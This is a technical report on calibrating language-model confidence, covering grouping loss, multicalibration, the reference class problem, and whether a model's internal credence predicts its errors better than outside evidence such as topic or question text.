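*Calibrating sufficiently* (Tasche, 2021) gives a short proof of this formula and calls the quantity grouping loss, following Kull and Flach. The loss arises because the policy groups together answers with different chances of being right. It also equals the variance in those chances at each value of S, averaged over the values of S.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) show in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* that the same split holds for every proper loss, with the average of d(b, q) as the extra loss. For the logarithmic score, this average is the conditional mutual information between outcome and credence given the evidence, which measures how much information about the outcome the credence adds to the evidence.

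In the thousand questions, the topic report for history is 0.82, but the chance of being right is 0.9 for four history answers in five and 0.5 for the fifth. The cost in history is therefore

0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256.

The chemistry figure is also 0.0256, since the report of 0.58 differs from the credence by 0.08 on four answers in five and by 0.32 on the fifth. Reporting by topic therefore has a loss of 0.17 + 0.0256 = 0.1956. Four-fifths of the extra loss comes from the 200 answers whose credence is unusual for their topic. With the logarithmic score, the loss is 0.576 for the topic report and 0.509 for the credence report.

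How much ignoring the credence increases the loss depends on how closely the topic predicts the credence. If every history answer had a credence of 0.9 and every chemistry answer 0.5, reports based only on topic would also be 0.9 and 0.5. Their loss would be 0.17, the same as for reports based on the credence. The table below varies the share of high-credence answers in history, and the share in chemistry is always one minus that. The last column gives the number of questions at which the expected gap in loss equals two standard errors.

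| High-credence share, history / chemistry | Loss when reporting by topic | Cost of ignoring credence | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.2100 | 0.0400 | 68 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.1956 | 0.0256 | 115 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.1844 | 0.0144 | 217 |
| 95% / 5% | 0.1776 | 0.0076 | 426 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.1716 | 0.0016 | 2,105 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.1700 | 0 | none suffices |

This loss affects only some users of the reports. Suppose a user relies on an answer only if its report is above some threshold θ, and loses θ by relying on a wrong answer and 1 − θ by discarding a right one. With a threshold of 0.7, a user who sees topic reports relies on all the history answers and discards all the chemistry answers. A user who sees the credence would treat 200 of those answers differently and lose 0.2 less on each in expectation, or 0.04 less per question overall. With a threshold below 0.5, both users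 rely on every answer, and above 0.9 both discard every answer, so seeing the credence makes no difference.

The loss of a user with one fixed threshold is a proper score but not a strictly proper one, so a policy can ignore useful information and still tie on it. Ehm and colleagues show that every proper score for a yes/no event is a weighted mixture of such threshold losses. The Brier loss weights all thresholds equally, so averaging the loss over thresholds from 0 to 1 and doubling it gives 0.0256 again.

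### Detecting the gap

A tester has to estimate the gap from a finite number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends scoring two systems on the same questions and analyzing the difference on each question, because this removes the variation the two systems' scores share. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends this paired comparison because it increases precision without requiring more questions.

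For the topic report and the credence report, the difference in Brier loss on one answer is (b − Y)² − (q − Y)². Its mean is the gap, 0.0256, and its standard deviation in the 80/20 example is about 0.137. The standard error over n questions is therefore 0.137/√n, and the gap equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 0.137² / 0.0256² ≈ 115.

If the tester scored the two reports on separate sets of questions, each set would need about 430.

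Even 115 paired questions give a rather weak test. The average gap would be two standard errors, so the measured gap will fall below that about half the time. Meeting Miller's conventional targets, a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, takes about 226 questions. The number is higher still if the questions are related. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, he found that accounting for the grouping roughly tripled the standard error of a model's score. If the same held for the difference between two reports, a tester would need about nine times as many questions.

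Smaller gaps take more questions to detect, as the last column of the table shows. For the model with credences of 0.72 and 0.68, the gap of 0.0004 takes about 8,400 questions to reach two standard errors. All these figures hold only if the tester already knows the best report for each policy. In practice, the tester would have to estimate those reports from other data, which adds further error.

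Holzmann and Eulert met a similar problem in finance. They simulated stock returns and forecast a loss threshold that returns should cross only 1% of the time. For forecasts one day ahead, using the history of returns made the average score 31% lower than ignoring it, where lower is better. For forecasts 66 days ahead, the score was only 2% lower, and 100,000 simulated days weren't enough to distinguish that difference from chance. They also show that their test reliably finds real gaps only if the forecasts are close to ideal. So when two policies tie in a test, there may still be a small real gap between them, or the model may have useful credence but use it badly.

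### Four relations between credence and outside evidence

The condition concerns what the credence adds to S, so we can't check it by looking at the credence alone. Medical statisticians face the same issue with new diagnostic markers. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* argues that a new marker should be judged by how much it improves prediction when added to the established markers, not by how well it predicts by itself.

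The credence can be informative by itself and still be redundant given S. Suppose that history answers are right 90% of the time and chemistry answers 50% of the time, whatever the model's credence, and that 80% of history answers and 20% of chemistry answers have the higher of two credence levels. The model might have only a rough sense of which questions are hard, while the topic determines the difficulty exactly. Answers at the higher level are then right 82% of the time and answers at the lower level 58% of the time, so calibrated credences would be 0.82 and 0.58. A calibrated model that states them honestly has a loss of 0.1956, while a policy that ignores credence and reports each topic's accuracy has a loss of 0.17. This is the running example with the roles of topic and credence exchanged.

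Neither policy in that comparison has all the information the other has, so the theorem about larger information sets doesn't apply directly. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (Krüger and Ziegel, 2019) covers such cases. Of two calibrated forecasts, one is at least as good as the other under every consistent score exactly when it is more spread out, meaning that the other has the same distribution as a mean-preserving contraction of it. In one example, the outcome is the sum of four independent quantities with the same distribution. A forecaster who knows the first two quantities does better on every score than one who knows only the third, even though the second forecaster has information the first lacks.

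Alternatively, the credence may carry no information about correctness, with or without S. Shared misconceptions could cause this. Kong and Schoenebeck ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. A model with the same misconception might answer Florida every time, so its credence, measured by agreement among repeated answers, would be as high as possible. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement was a poor substitute for stated confidence in the two models it tested, because independent attempts often repeated the same error. If such errors were common enough for confident answers to be right no more often than doubtful ones, the best policy would ignore the credence.

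But a credence that looks useless overall may be useful once the topic is known. Suppose that high-credence answers are right 90% of the time in history and 50% of the time in chemistry, that low-credence answers are right 50% of the time in history and 90% of the time in chemistry, and that all four combinations are equally common. Accuracy is then 70% at each level of credence and 70% in each topic, so neither helps alone, and a report based on only one of them has a loss of 0.21. A report based on both has a loss of 0.17, so ignoring the credence when the topic is known raises the loss by 0.04.

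A biased credence can also be informative. Suppose the model in the running example gives the same answers but is overconfident, with credences of 0.99 and 0.8 instead of 0.9 and 0.5. Reporting these credences gives a loss of 0.219, which is worse than reporting 0.7 every time. The best policy corrects the credence, reporting 0.9 when it is 0.99 and 0.5 when it is 0.8, and its loss is again 0.17. So a policy can do better by using the credence, even if it never reports it.

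Random noise in the credence also needs correcting. In an example from Krüger and Ziegel, a forecaster sees a good forecast with noise added, and does best by shrinking it towards the mean. If the noise has the same variance as the original forecast, the forecaster should move it halfway to the mean. The correction may also have to depend on S, for instance if the model is overconfident only about chemistry.

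Finally, the credence and the outside evidence may each add something. For example, suppose history answers are 95% accurate when credence is high and 65% when it is low, chemistry answers are 75% and 45% accurate, and all four groups are equally common. Reporting each group's accuracy gives the lowest loss, 0.1775. Ignoring the credence raises the loss by 0.0225, and ignoring the topic raises it by 0.01. Even perfectly honest reports of a calibrated credence therefore score worse than the best reports, because they leave out what the topic adds.

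The model is right 70% of the time in all these examples, so the constant report always has a loss of 0.21. The table gives the lowest loss each kind of policy can reach.

| Credence is | Topic only | Credence only | Both | Cost of ignoring credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| redundant given topic | 0.1700 | 0.1956 | 0.1700 | 0 |
| uninformative (accuracy 82% and 58% by topic) | 0.1956 | 0.2100 | 0.1956 | 0 |
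| informative but biased | 0.1956 | 0.1700 | 0.1700 | 0.0256 |
| informative alongside topic | 0.2000 | 0.1875 | 0.1775 | 0.0225 |

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tested the same condition in physicians. Emergency departments use a risk score, computed from nine inputs, to help decide which patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding to admit. The researchers wanted to know whether physicians' decisions contained information about the right outcome that those inputs did not. They paired patients with the most similar inputs possible and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair with probability one half, repeating this many times. If the decisions carried no further information, the swapped versions should do about as well as the real ones. The test gave strong evidence that the physicians were adding information beyond the inputs, even though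 the risk score was arguably more accurate than they were.

A tester could do the same with a language model by pairing questions that match on S and swapping their credences. In the running example, the tester would pair high-credence history answers with low-credence ones and keep the pairs in which exactly one answer is right. The high-credence answer is right in 90% of these pairs, compared with the 50% expected if credence and correctness were independent given S. Matching on topic can show that credence helps predict correctness beyond what the topic predicts, but not whether it helps beyond what the question's wording predicts.

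### Could the input always replace the internal state?

A network computes its internal state from its input, so if S is the entire input, S determines C and the condition holds automatically. This seems to imply that outside evidence can always replace the credence, and that no score could ever require a model to use the credence.

The premise is correct if the policy can do unlimited computation on the input, but that assumption sets an unattainable standard. Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same question. The question then determines both the model's answer and the correct one, so it determines whether they agree. An unlimited policy would report 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. Any uncertain report, including an honest statement of the credence, would score worse. Nobody grades a language model against that standard, because no real policy can meet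 it.

A real policy computes only certain features of its input, such as the topic, a few telling words, or how obscure a name is, so S has to stand for those features, which usually don't determine the credence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) formalize how computational limits restrict usable information in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In Shannon's information theory, processing a message can never increase the information it carries about something else. An encrypted message is therefore exactly as informative as the decrypted one, since unlimited computation could recover either from the other. But the decrypted message is much more useful to anyone who has to act on it.

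Xu and colleagues therefore measure information relative to a family V of predictors that an observer can use. The remaining uncertainty about Y given some evidence is the lowest expected logarithmic loss that any predictor in V can achieve with that evidence. The information in the evidence is how much it reduces this loss compared with predicting without it. Under this definition, computation can create usable information, as decryption does. If V contains only rules based on topic and wording, a credence that the network computes over many layers can lower the achievable loss, even though it adds no Shannon information to the input.

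*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) uses the same idea to combine human judgement with algorithms. It divides the cases into groups within which no predictor in a chosen class can tell one outcome from the other well. If a second signal varies with the outcome inside a group, a straight-line fit on that signal beats every predictor in the class there. The improvement in squared error is at least four times the squared covariance of signal and outcome, apart from a small allowance for how well the groups were formed. Applied to credence within history, where topic can't separate the answers, the theorem guarantees an improvement of about 0.0026. The actual improvement is 0.0256, so the guarantee is conservative, but it holds for any class of predictors, however complex.

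Allowing a larger class of policies can make the credence redundant again. A policy that could rerun most of the network on the question would compute the credence, or something equivalent to it, without reading it from the original internal state. It would score as well as a policy that did read it, though it is debatable whether it would still count as ignoring the credence.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) defines introspection in a model as learning about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. The paper compares a model that fails this standard to someone who wakes up and reads a thermometer that an experimenter used while they slept.

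In their experiments, four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, was high or low. The models nearly always said "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's. Anyone who had read the prompt could therefore have produced the same reports, at least about temperature.

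The objection also leaves out the fact that language models usually draw their answers at random. Suppose a model answers "Stockholm" to the Olympics question in 70% of attempts and "London" in the rest. Computation on the question alone can't determine which answer a particular attempt will produce. A policy that uses only the question must therefore give every attempt the same report, and the best such report is 0.7, with a loss of 0.21. If the model's internal confidence after answering is even slightly lower for "London" than for "Stockholm", a suitable correction of that confidence separates the two answers and brings the loss to zero.

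*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) similarly observes that when a model predicts its own behaviour by simulating a response, an outside observer can't recover that response from the prompt. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, the confidence signal was much weaker before the answer than after it. A linear readout explained about 20% of the variance (R²) at the last token before the answer and about 75% just after the answer.

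*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) points out that attempts at the same question share its difficulty but can differ in correctness. With difficulty held constant, the models' stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), hidden states from early in the models' reasoning added little information about correctness beyond question difficulty when the test compared different questions, but they still separated right from wrong answers to the same question.

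Random sampling is a problem only for policies that read the question but not the answer. A policy that reads both can tell "Stockholm" from "London" as well as the model can, and the question and answer together again determine the state that the network computes from them. For such a policy, whether S can replace C depends on how much of that computation the policy can carry out.

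## Coarse and fine reference classes

The constant report and the topic report both pass a calibration check when the tester pools all 1,000 answers, but only the topic report passes when the tester checks history and chemistry separately. The model gets 82% of the history questions and 58% of the chemistry questions right, so a constant 0.7 is 12 points too low in history and 12 points too high in chemistry. The topic report uses those two accuracies as its confidence levels.

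The topic report also fails if the tester sorts the answers by internal credence. Of the 500 high-credence answers, 400 are in history and get a report of 0.82, while 100 are in chemistry and get 0.58. The average report is 0.772, but 90% of these answers are right. The table shows the average report in each class, and its top row shows the accuracy that the average should match.

| | All | History | Chemistry | High credence | Low credence |
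|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 on every question | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 or 0.6, by biased coin | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Topic | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.772 | 0.628 |
| Credence | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) distinguishes four kinds of calibration. Overall calibration requires only that the average report match the overall accuracy, so a model that reported 1.0 and 0.4 instead of 0.9 and 0.5 would still satisfy it. Probability calibration, the ordinary kind, checks each reported value separately. Subset calibration applies the check within a chosen subset of cases. Information-based calibration applies it within every subset that someone could pick out using the information available when the forecast was made.

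### What grouping by credence forces

Let R be the report, C the internal credence and Y the outcome. Suppose the reports are right on average within each level of credence, which means that E[R − Y | C] = 0 at every level that occurs. Since the expectation of a difference is the difference of the expectations,

E[R | C] = E[Y | C].

If answers at one level of credence are right 40 points more often than answers at another, the average report must be 40 points higher too. Multiplying both sides of the calibration equation by the credence C and averaging shows that the report's covariance with credence must equal the outcome's. In the thousand questions, the outcome's covariance is 0.04. The topic report's is only 0.0144, so it tracks credence statistically but too weakly to pass. Where accuracy doesn't vary with credence, the average report needn't vary either.

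The result guarantees only statistical tracking. Suppose that 90% of history answers and 10% of chemistry answers have high credence, and that a policy reports 0.95 for every history answer and 0.45 for every chemistry answer. Its average report is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9 among high-credence answers and 0.5 among low-credence answers, so it passes exactly. But it doesn't track the credence causally, because its reports depend only on the topic. It also isn't calibrated in the ordinary sense, since only 86% of the history answers are right.

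Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, call this requirement on averages group-conditional unbiasedness. A stricter condition, E[Y | R, C] = R, requires each reported value to match the accuracy of the answers that receive it within each level of credence. The policy above fails this condition because it reports 0.95 for high-credence history answers, which are right 90% of the time. If the report gives no evidence of correctness beyond the credence, then E[Y | R, C] = E[Y | C], so the condition requires every report to equal the accuracy at its level of credence.

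A policy that ignores the model's credence can pass the stricter check only if outside evidence already determines what the report should be, as when the topic fixes the credence exactly. Even then, the policy's reports track the credence only statistically.

The proof holds whether or not C is a credence. If the tester grouped questions by length, calibration within each class would require the average report to vary with length wherever accuracy did. If the tester grouped answers by whether they were right, it would require a report of 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. So passing a check within classes shows that the reports carry the information that defines the classes, but not how they came to carry it. Requiring a model to pass is reasonable only if it could have had that information when it answered.

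### Grouping loss

A tester can try to measure the differences between answers that calibrated reports may hide. Let Q = E[Y | X] be the chance that an answer is right given the whole input X. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) applies grouping loss to the reports. Under the Brier loss, grouping loss is the variance of Q among answers with the same report, averaged over the reports. In one of the paper's examples, a calibrated classifier assigns a 60% risk of cancer to everyone in a group, but everyone in one half of the group has cancer and only 20% of the other half do.

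The refinement term of the Brier loss is the sum of the grouping loss and the irreducible loss, which remains even if every report equals Q. If the credence in the thousand questions captures everything the input reveals about correctness, the constant report's refinement term of 0.21 consists of a grouping loss of 0.04 and an irreducible loss of 0.17.

Nobody can observe Q directly, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to find a lower bound. The tester takes the answers that share a report, divides them into regions and measures the accuracy in each. By the law of total variance,

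grouping loss = variance between regions + variance within regions,

with both terms averaged over the reports. The tester can estimate the first term, and the second is never negative. If answers with a report of 0.7 divide into equal halves with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.8, for example, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.01. For the constant report on the thousand questions, dividing by topic reveals 0.0144 of the 0.04, and dividing by credence reveals all of it. A low estimate may therefore just mean that the tester chose uninformative regions.

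The estimate can also be too high, because testers usually sort reports into bins. A bin running from 0.5 to 1, for example, mixes answers whose reports differed. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate how much binning adds and subtract it.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, looked for grouping loss in language models. They used a knowledge base to write about 10,000 questions each on people's birth years, the founders of businesses and the composers of pieces of music. In one test, Mistral-7B gave birth years for 5,000 people, and the researchers measured its confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Its confidence was close to its accuracy over all 5,000 answers. When the researchers split the answers by nationality, the match was still satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost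 all Indian and Chinese people. Splitting the answers by how often other Wikipedia pages link to a person also revealed differences, though smaller ones.

### Multicalibration

Checking one set of classes doesn't protect against errors in another. Multicalibration, an idea from research on algorithmic fairness, requires calibration in many groups at once, and the groups may overlap. Exact multicalibration over a collection of groups requires

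E[Y | R = p, g] = p

for every group g in the collection and every report p that occurs in it. In practice, the average squared error within each group has to stay below a tolerance, which is looser for smaller groups.

A simple algorithm achieves this by repeatedly finding the combination of group and report with the largest squared error, weighted by its share of the answers, and moving those reports to the observed accuracy. Before rounding, each correction lowers the Brier loss by exactly the weighted squared error it removes, so the process must end.

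The algorithm starts from a report of 0.7 for every answer, with history and chemistry as the groups. It makes two corrections, each of which lowers the loss by 0.5 × 0.12² = 0.0072. The result is the topic report, and the loss falls from 0.21 to 0.1956. If the tester then adds high and low credence as groups, the largest errors are in the 100 low-credence history answers and the 100 high-credence chemistry answers. Correcting each of these sets lowers the loss by 0.1 × 0.32² = 0.0102. After the algorithm also corrects the other 800 answers, the reports equal the credences and the loss is 0.17.

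Detommaso and colleagues tried this on four language models and six sets of questions. They started from the probability a model gave to "True" rather than "False" when asked whether its answer was correct. They grouped the prompts by clustering them by meaning, or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it concerned mathematics.

On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with many subjects, the starting score had an average Brier loss of 0.305. Simple rescaling without groups lowered it to 0.228, and the best multicalibration method lowered it to 0.225. The plain algorithm described above reached only 0.252 because it overfitted to small groups. The improved method corrects larger sets of answers at a time and stops when the loss on separate data no longer falls.

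They also measured the squared calibration error within each MMLU subject, with groups based on the yes-or-no questions. In law, multicalibration reduced the error from 0.126 to 0.009, and the simple rescaling reduced it to 0.010 without the groups. Ordinary recalibration by bins reduced it only to 0.048. In religion, ordinary binning did better than multicalibration (0.033 against 0.064). Most of the improvement in this study therefore came from correcting the overall level of the scores.

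The groups appear to matter more in other work. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) scored individual claims in biographies written by language models. Standard calibration methods worked well over the whole set but failed in demographic subgroups, such as biographies of women. Adding group information improved calibration both within the subgroups and overall.

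Manggala, Mastakouri and colleagues (2024), in *QA-Calibration of Language Model Confidence Scores*, used groups that don't overlap. They used a small separate model to turn each question and answer into a vector, and a tree to divide the vectors into regions of similar content. With one prompt, Mistral's stated confidence on MMLU had an average calibration error of 0.639 within these regions. Ordinary binning lowered the error to 0.352. Adjusting confidence separately by region, while sharing information between regions, lowered it to 0.149. The comparison gives the second method an advantage, because the researchers used the same regions to fit it and to measure the error.

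Finer groups also need more data. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in every bin of every region, Manggala and colleagues recommend about 300 answers per bin when there are 1,000 answers in total, and about 500 per bin when there are 20,000. The thousand questions would therefore support only three bins. These bin sizes are conservative because the guarantee covers all bins at once and requires no assumptions about the data. For a single class of 100 answers, half of them right, the standard error of the accuracy is only 5 percentage points.

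### Groups from text and groups from internal signals

Detommaso, Liu and Manggala and their colleagues form their groups from text, so anyone who can read the question and answer can reconstruct them. Calibration within these groups does not force reports to carry any information beyond what is in the text. Calibration forces reports to vary with credence only if the groups separate answers with different credences.

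Reasoning traces, the working that many models write out before they answer, are a less clear case. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) grouped Qwen3-8B's answers both by topic and by features of the trace. They used a language model to check each trace for features such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim.

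Grouping answers by topic alone had hidden large errors. Among computer-security answers that the topic-calibrated predictor gave a 70–80% chance of being correct, the average prediction was 76.1% and the accuracy was 74.7%. But only 50.0% of the answers whose traces contained several plausible candidates were right, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The percentages imply small groups, of about 34 and 53 answers, and the researchers chose the case as an illustration, but the gap is far too large to be sampling noise alone.

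The comparison across whole benchmarks is stronger evidence. The table gives the Brier loss on answers not used to fit the corrections.

| Groups used for calibration | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Reasoning trace | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Both | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

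Adding trace groups to topic groups lowered the loss by 4.5% to 15.0%. On three of the benchmarks, topic groups added almost nothing once the predictor used trace groups. On PopQA, whose questions cover people and things of varying fame, topic groups were more useful than trace groups.

Hesitation in a trace between two answers may reflect a low credence or just a question with two tempting answers. Fedorova and colleagues don't need to determine which, because their method works as long as the features predict errors, even if the trace misrepresents how the model reached its answer. The method's success therefore doesn't show that the traces reveal the model's credence.

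Chen and colleagues did use internal signals, training a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups using the activations in the model's top layer, and then recalibrating each group separately. The results below are for LLaMA-7B's answers about composers, with confidence taken from agreement. Their Brier loss counts right and wrong answers separately, so these figures are twice the size of those used elsewhere in this report.

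| LLaMA-7B on composers | Brier loss | Calibration loss | Grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before recalibration | 0.587 | 0.256 | 0.047 |
| Ordinary recalibration | 0.339 | 0.002 | 0.088 |
| Recalibration by group | 0.271 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Ordinary recalibration almost removed the calibration loss but nearly doubled the estimated grouping loss, probably because the fitted correction was a step function, which gives the same new value to answers that used to have different ones. Recalibrating by group reduced both losses, though it had no advantage on open-ended questions.

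These groups still aren't credence classes. The tree's input was the activations for the question, which encode the question's subject as well as any uncertainty about the answer, so a split in the tree could be a proxy for nationality or fame.

Detommaso and colleagues started with the token probability of "True", which is closer to a credence because it is one of the usual proxies for it. Ordinary recalibration of that score makes the corrected reports right on average at each level of the proxy, apart from rounding and sampling error. The corrected reports therefore meet the condition in the forcing result, but only because a program outside the model read the score and looked up the matching accuracy.

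### One question per class

If the tester keeps dividing the classes, each question-answer pair eventually becomes its own class. Fedorova and colleagues note that a predictor multicalibrated over all such classes must equal E[Y | X], the true probability of a right answer given the input. This predictor has no grouping loss, and no other report based on X has a lower Brier loss.

This requirement can't be checked one answer at a time. The accuracy in a class of one is always 100% or 0%, so it never matches a report of 0.7, even if 0.7 is the true probability. Classes have too few questions to measure accuracy well before they shrink to one question each. Ten yes-or-no features can divide questions into 1,024 classes, which is more classes than the tester's thousand questions can fill.

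Detommaso and colleagues add that the true probability may not be a meaningful target, because it may be 0 or 1 once the question and the answer are fixed. Repeated attempts at the Olympics question are 70% accurate only if the tester pools the "Stockholm" and "London" answers.

A proper score is best on average when the reported probabilities are the true ones, but it doesn't show how close the reports are to the truth. Perez-Lebel and colleagues point out that a classifier with a Brier loss of 0.15 could be as good as possible or far from it, depending on how much of that loss is irreducible.

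*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives a way to improve forecasts without knowing individual probabilities. If two forecasters often disagree widely, the cases where one gives a much higher probability than the other form a reference class. For example, the topic report gives 0.82 to the 100 low-credence history answers, and the credence report gives 0.5. These differ by 0.32, so whatever the accuracy in that class, at least one report must be off by 0.16 or more. Here half the answers are right, so the tester should correct the topic report. Repeating this with enough data leaves two forecasters who rarely disagree by much, and each correction lowers the Brier loss.

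### Whether any class is privileged

Philosophers call the underlying difficulty the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, its probability depends on which one we use, and often nothing about the event determines which to choose. For example, a low-credence history answer in the thousand questions has a 70% chance of being right if we group it with all the model's answers, 82% if we group it with the history answers, and 50% if we group it with the low-credence answers.

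Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the problem affect other informative theories of probability as well as those that define probability as frequency. He thinks part of the problem goes away if we treat every probability as conditional on something. On that view, "82% given history" and "50% given low credence" don't conflict. But he grants that we still have to decide which conditional probability to rely on. A model that has to state one number faces the same decision.

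One traditional answer is to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics. In the thousand-question example, this rule favors grouping answers by credence, because answers with the same credence are equally accurate in both subjects. The rule may not settle which class to use if topic and credence each help predict accuracy. In the earlier example of this, 80% of history answers and 55% of low-credence answers were right. Neither class contains the other, so a tester with only those two figures has no basis for preferring one. The accuracy of low-credence history answers was 65%, but a tester needs enough answers in that combined class to find this out.

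The relevant class can also depend on the purpose of the report. Manggala and colleagues imagine one user who asks about countries and another who asks about politics, both getting answers with 80% confidence. If the first user's answers are all wrong and the second user's are all right, an average over both is of little use to either. Users can identify the topic of their question but can't see the model's credence, so they have good reason to want calibration by topic.

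Calibration by topic still doesn't give a report one fixed meaning. Fairness researchers often say that calibration within groups makes a risk score mean the same thing whichever group a person belongs to. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that this reading has its own reference class problem. For example, the topic report of 0.82 matches the accuracy of history answers as a whole, but those answers are 90% accurate when credence is high and 50% accurate when it is low.

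Grouping answers by credence doesn't make a calibration check a test of honesty. Honesty depends on whether the report matches the credence, but the check still compares reports with accuracy. The model from the first section, with a credence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 70%, fails if it honestly reports 0.9 and passes if it misstates its credence as 0.7. In the example where topic and credence both help predict accuracy, the most accurate policy is to report 0.65 for a low-credence history answer, and this passes the check at every level of credence. But the model's calibrated credence in that answer is 0.55, so the report misstates it.

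Credence classes are therefore special only for testing whether reports reflect what the credence indicates about correctness. If the credence is calibrated and the report adds no other evidence, passing the strict check means that every report equals the credence. Without those two assumptions, a calibration check doesn't test honesty, whichever reference class is used.

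## Whether internal states predict errors better than outside evidence

A policy that ignores a model's credence can match one that uses it only if the credence adds no information about which answers are right beyond what the outside evidence provides. We can stipulate whether this holds for the thousand questions, but for a real model someone has to measure it.

Researchers usually test this by training several predictors of the same model's errors. One uses the model's own activations, one uses another model's activations on the same question, and one uses only the text of the question. If the model's own activations give the best predictions, they seem to contain information that isn't available from outside the model, which researchers call privileged self-knowledge. If they only tie with the other sources, an outside predictor could apparently determine equally well when the model should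 hedge.

### The self-prediction test

The comparison between models comes from *Looking Inward*, a paper on introspection by Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025). They count a model as introspecting on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the same training data and query, does not. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own behavior, such as the second character of its reply to a prompt, and fine-tuned other models on the same records of that behavior.

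On tasks that neither model had trained on, Llama 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was right about itself 49.4% of the time, and Llama was right about GPT-4o 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in ability can't explain the advantage. More data didn't remove it either. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. But the models failed at harder versions of the task, such as naming the main character of a story they would write.

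Later results are mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models how often they would do things like cave to pushback or misuse a tool. Even when the models saw the exact test items, their predictions correlated at only 0.24 with their behavior, while their answers about "capable AI agents in general" correlated at 0.28 with it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting its behavior than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

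None of these tests concerns whether the model's answers are correct. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might predict the second character of its reply by computing the reply internally, but computing a reply doesn't reveal whether it is true. A model could be certain that it will answer "Stockholm" and have no information about whether Stockholm is right. They mention an earlier experiment by Kadavath and colleagues that comes closer to testing correctness. In it, a model was somewhat better calibrated about its own knowledge than a second model fine-tuned on the same data.

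### What the question gives away

Many errors are predictable from the question alone. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) ran each question through a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many of the answers. They trained a classifier on its output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would be right. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and between 0.67 and 0.70 on five other sets. This worked partly because Llama's accuracy varied widely by subject, as the model's accuracy does between history and chemistry in the running example.

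A probe on Llama's own activations scored 0.89 on ParaRel. When the test questions came from subjects absent from the training data, the text classifier fell to 0.58 and the probe to 0.70, so the probe's lead grew from 0.06 to about 0.13. On Explain, which calls for long answers, the same change cut the lead from 0.15 to 0.07. The apparent benefit of using a model's own activations therefore depends heavily on the test questions.

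The advantage of internal states over outside evidence also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with four classifiers that used only features of the question, and measured each probe's margin in accuracy over the best of the four. For Llama 3.2 3B, the margin was 21 to 25 percentage points on two public question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA. These margins were 5.7 and 2.2 times those of Qwen3-1.7B. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, because a larger Qwen model's margin was within two points of the smaller one's. Kazei notes that Llama 3 was trained to refuse questions it had been answering confidently and wrongly, and that the published reports on Qwen3 describe no similar training.

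A much cruder baseline, a classifier trained on word counts from the question, did well in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues. They trained probes at 21 depths in each network and recorded the earliest depth at which a probe became informative, meaning that its AUROC reached 0.65 there and at the next depth. For factual questions, this was usually only 5% of the way through the network. The word-count classifier, which gave rare words more weight, did at least as well as the earliest informative probe in 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set. For example, on questions about obscure subjects, a probe one layer into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.70 and the classifier scored 0.79.

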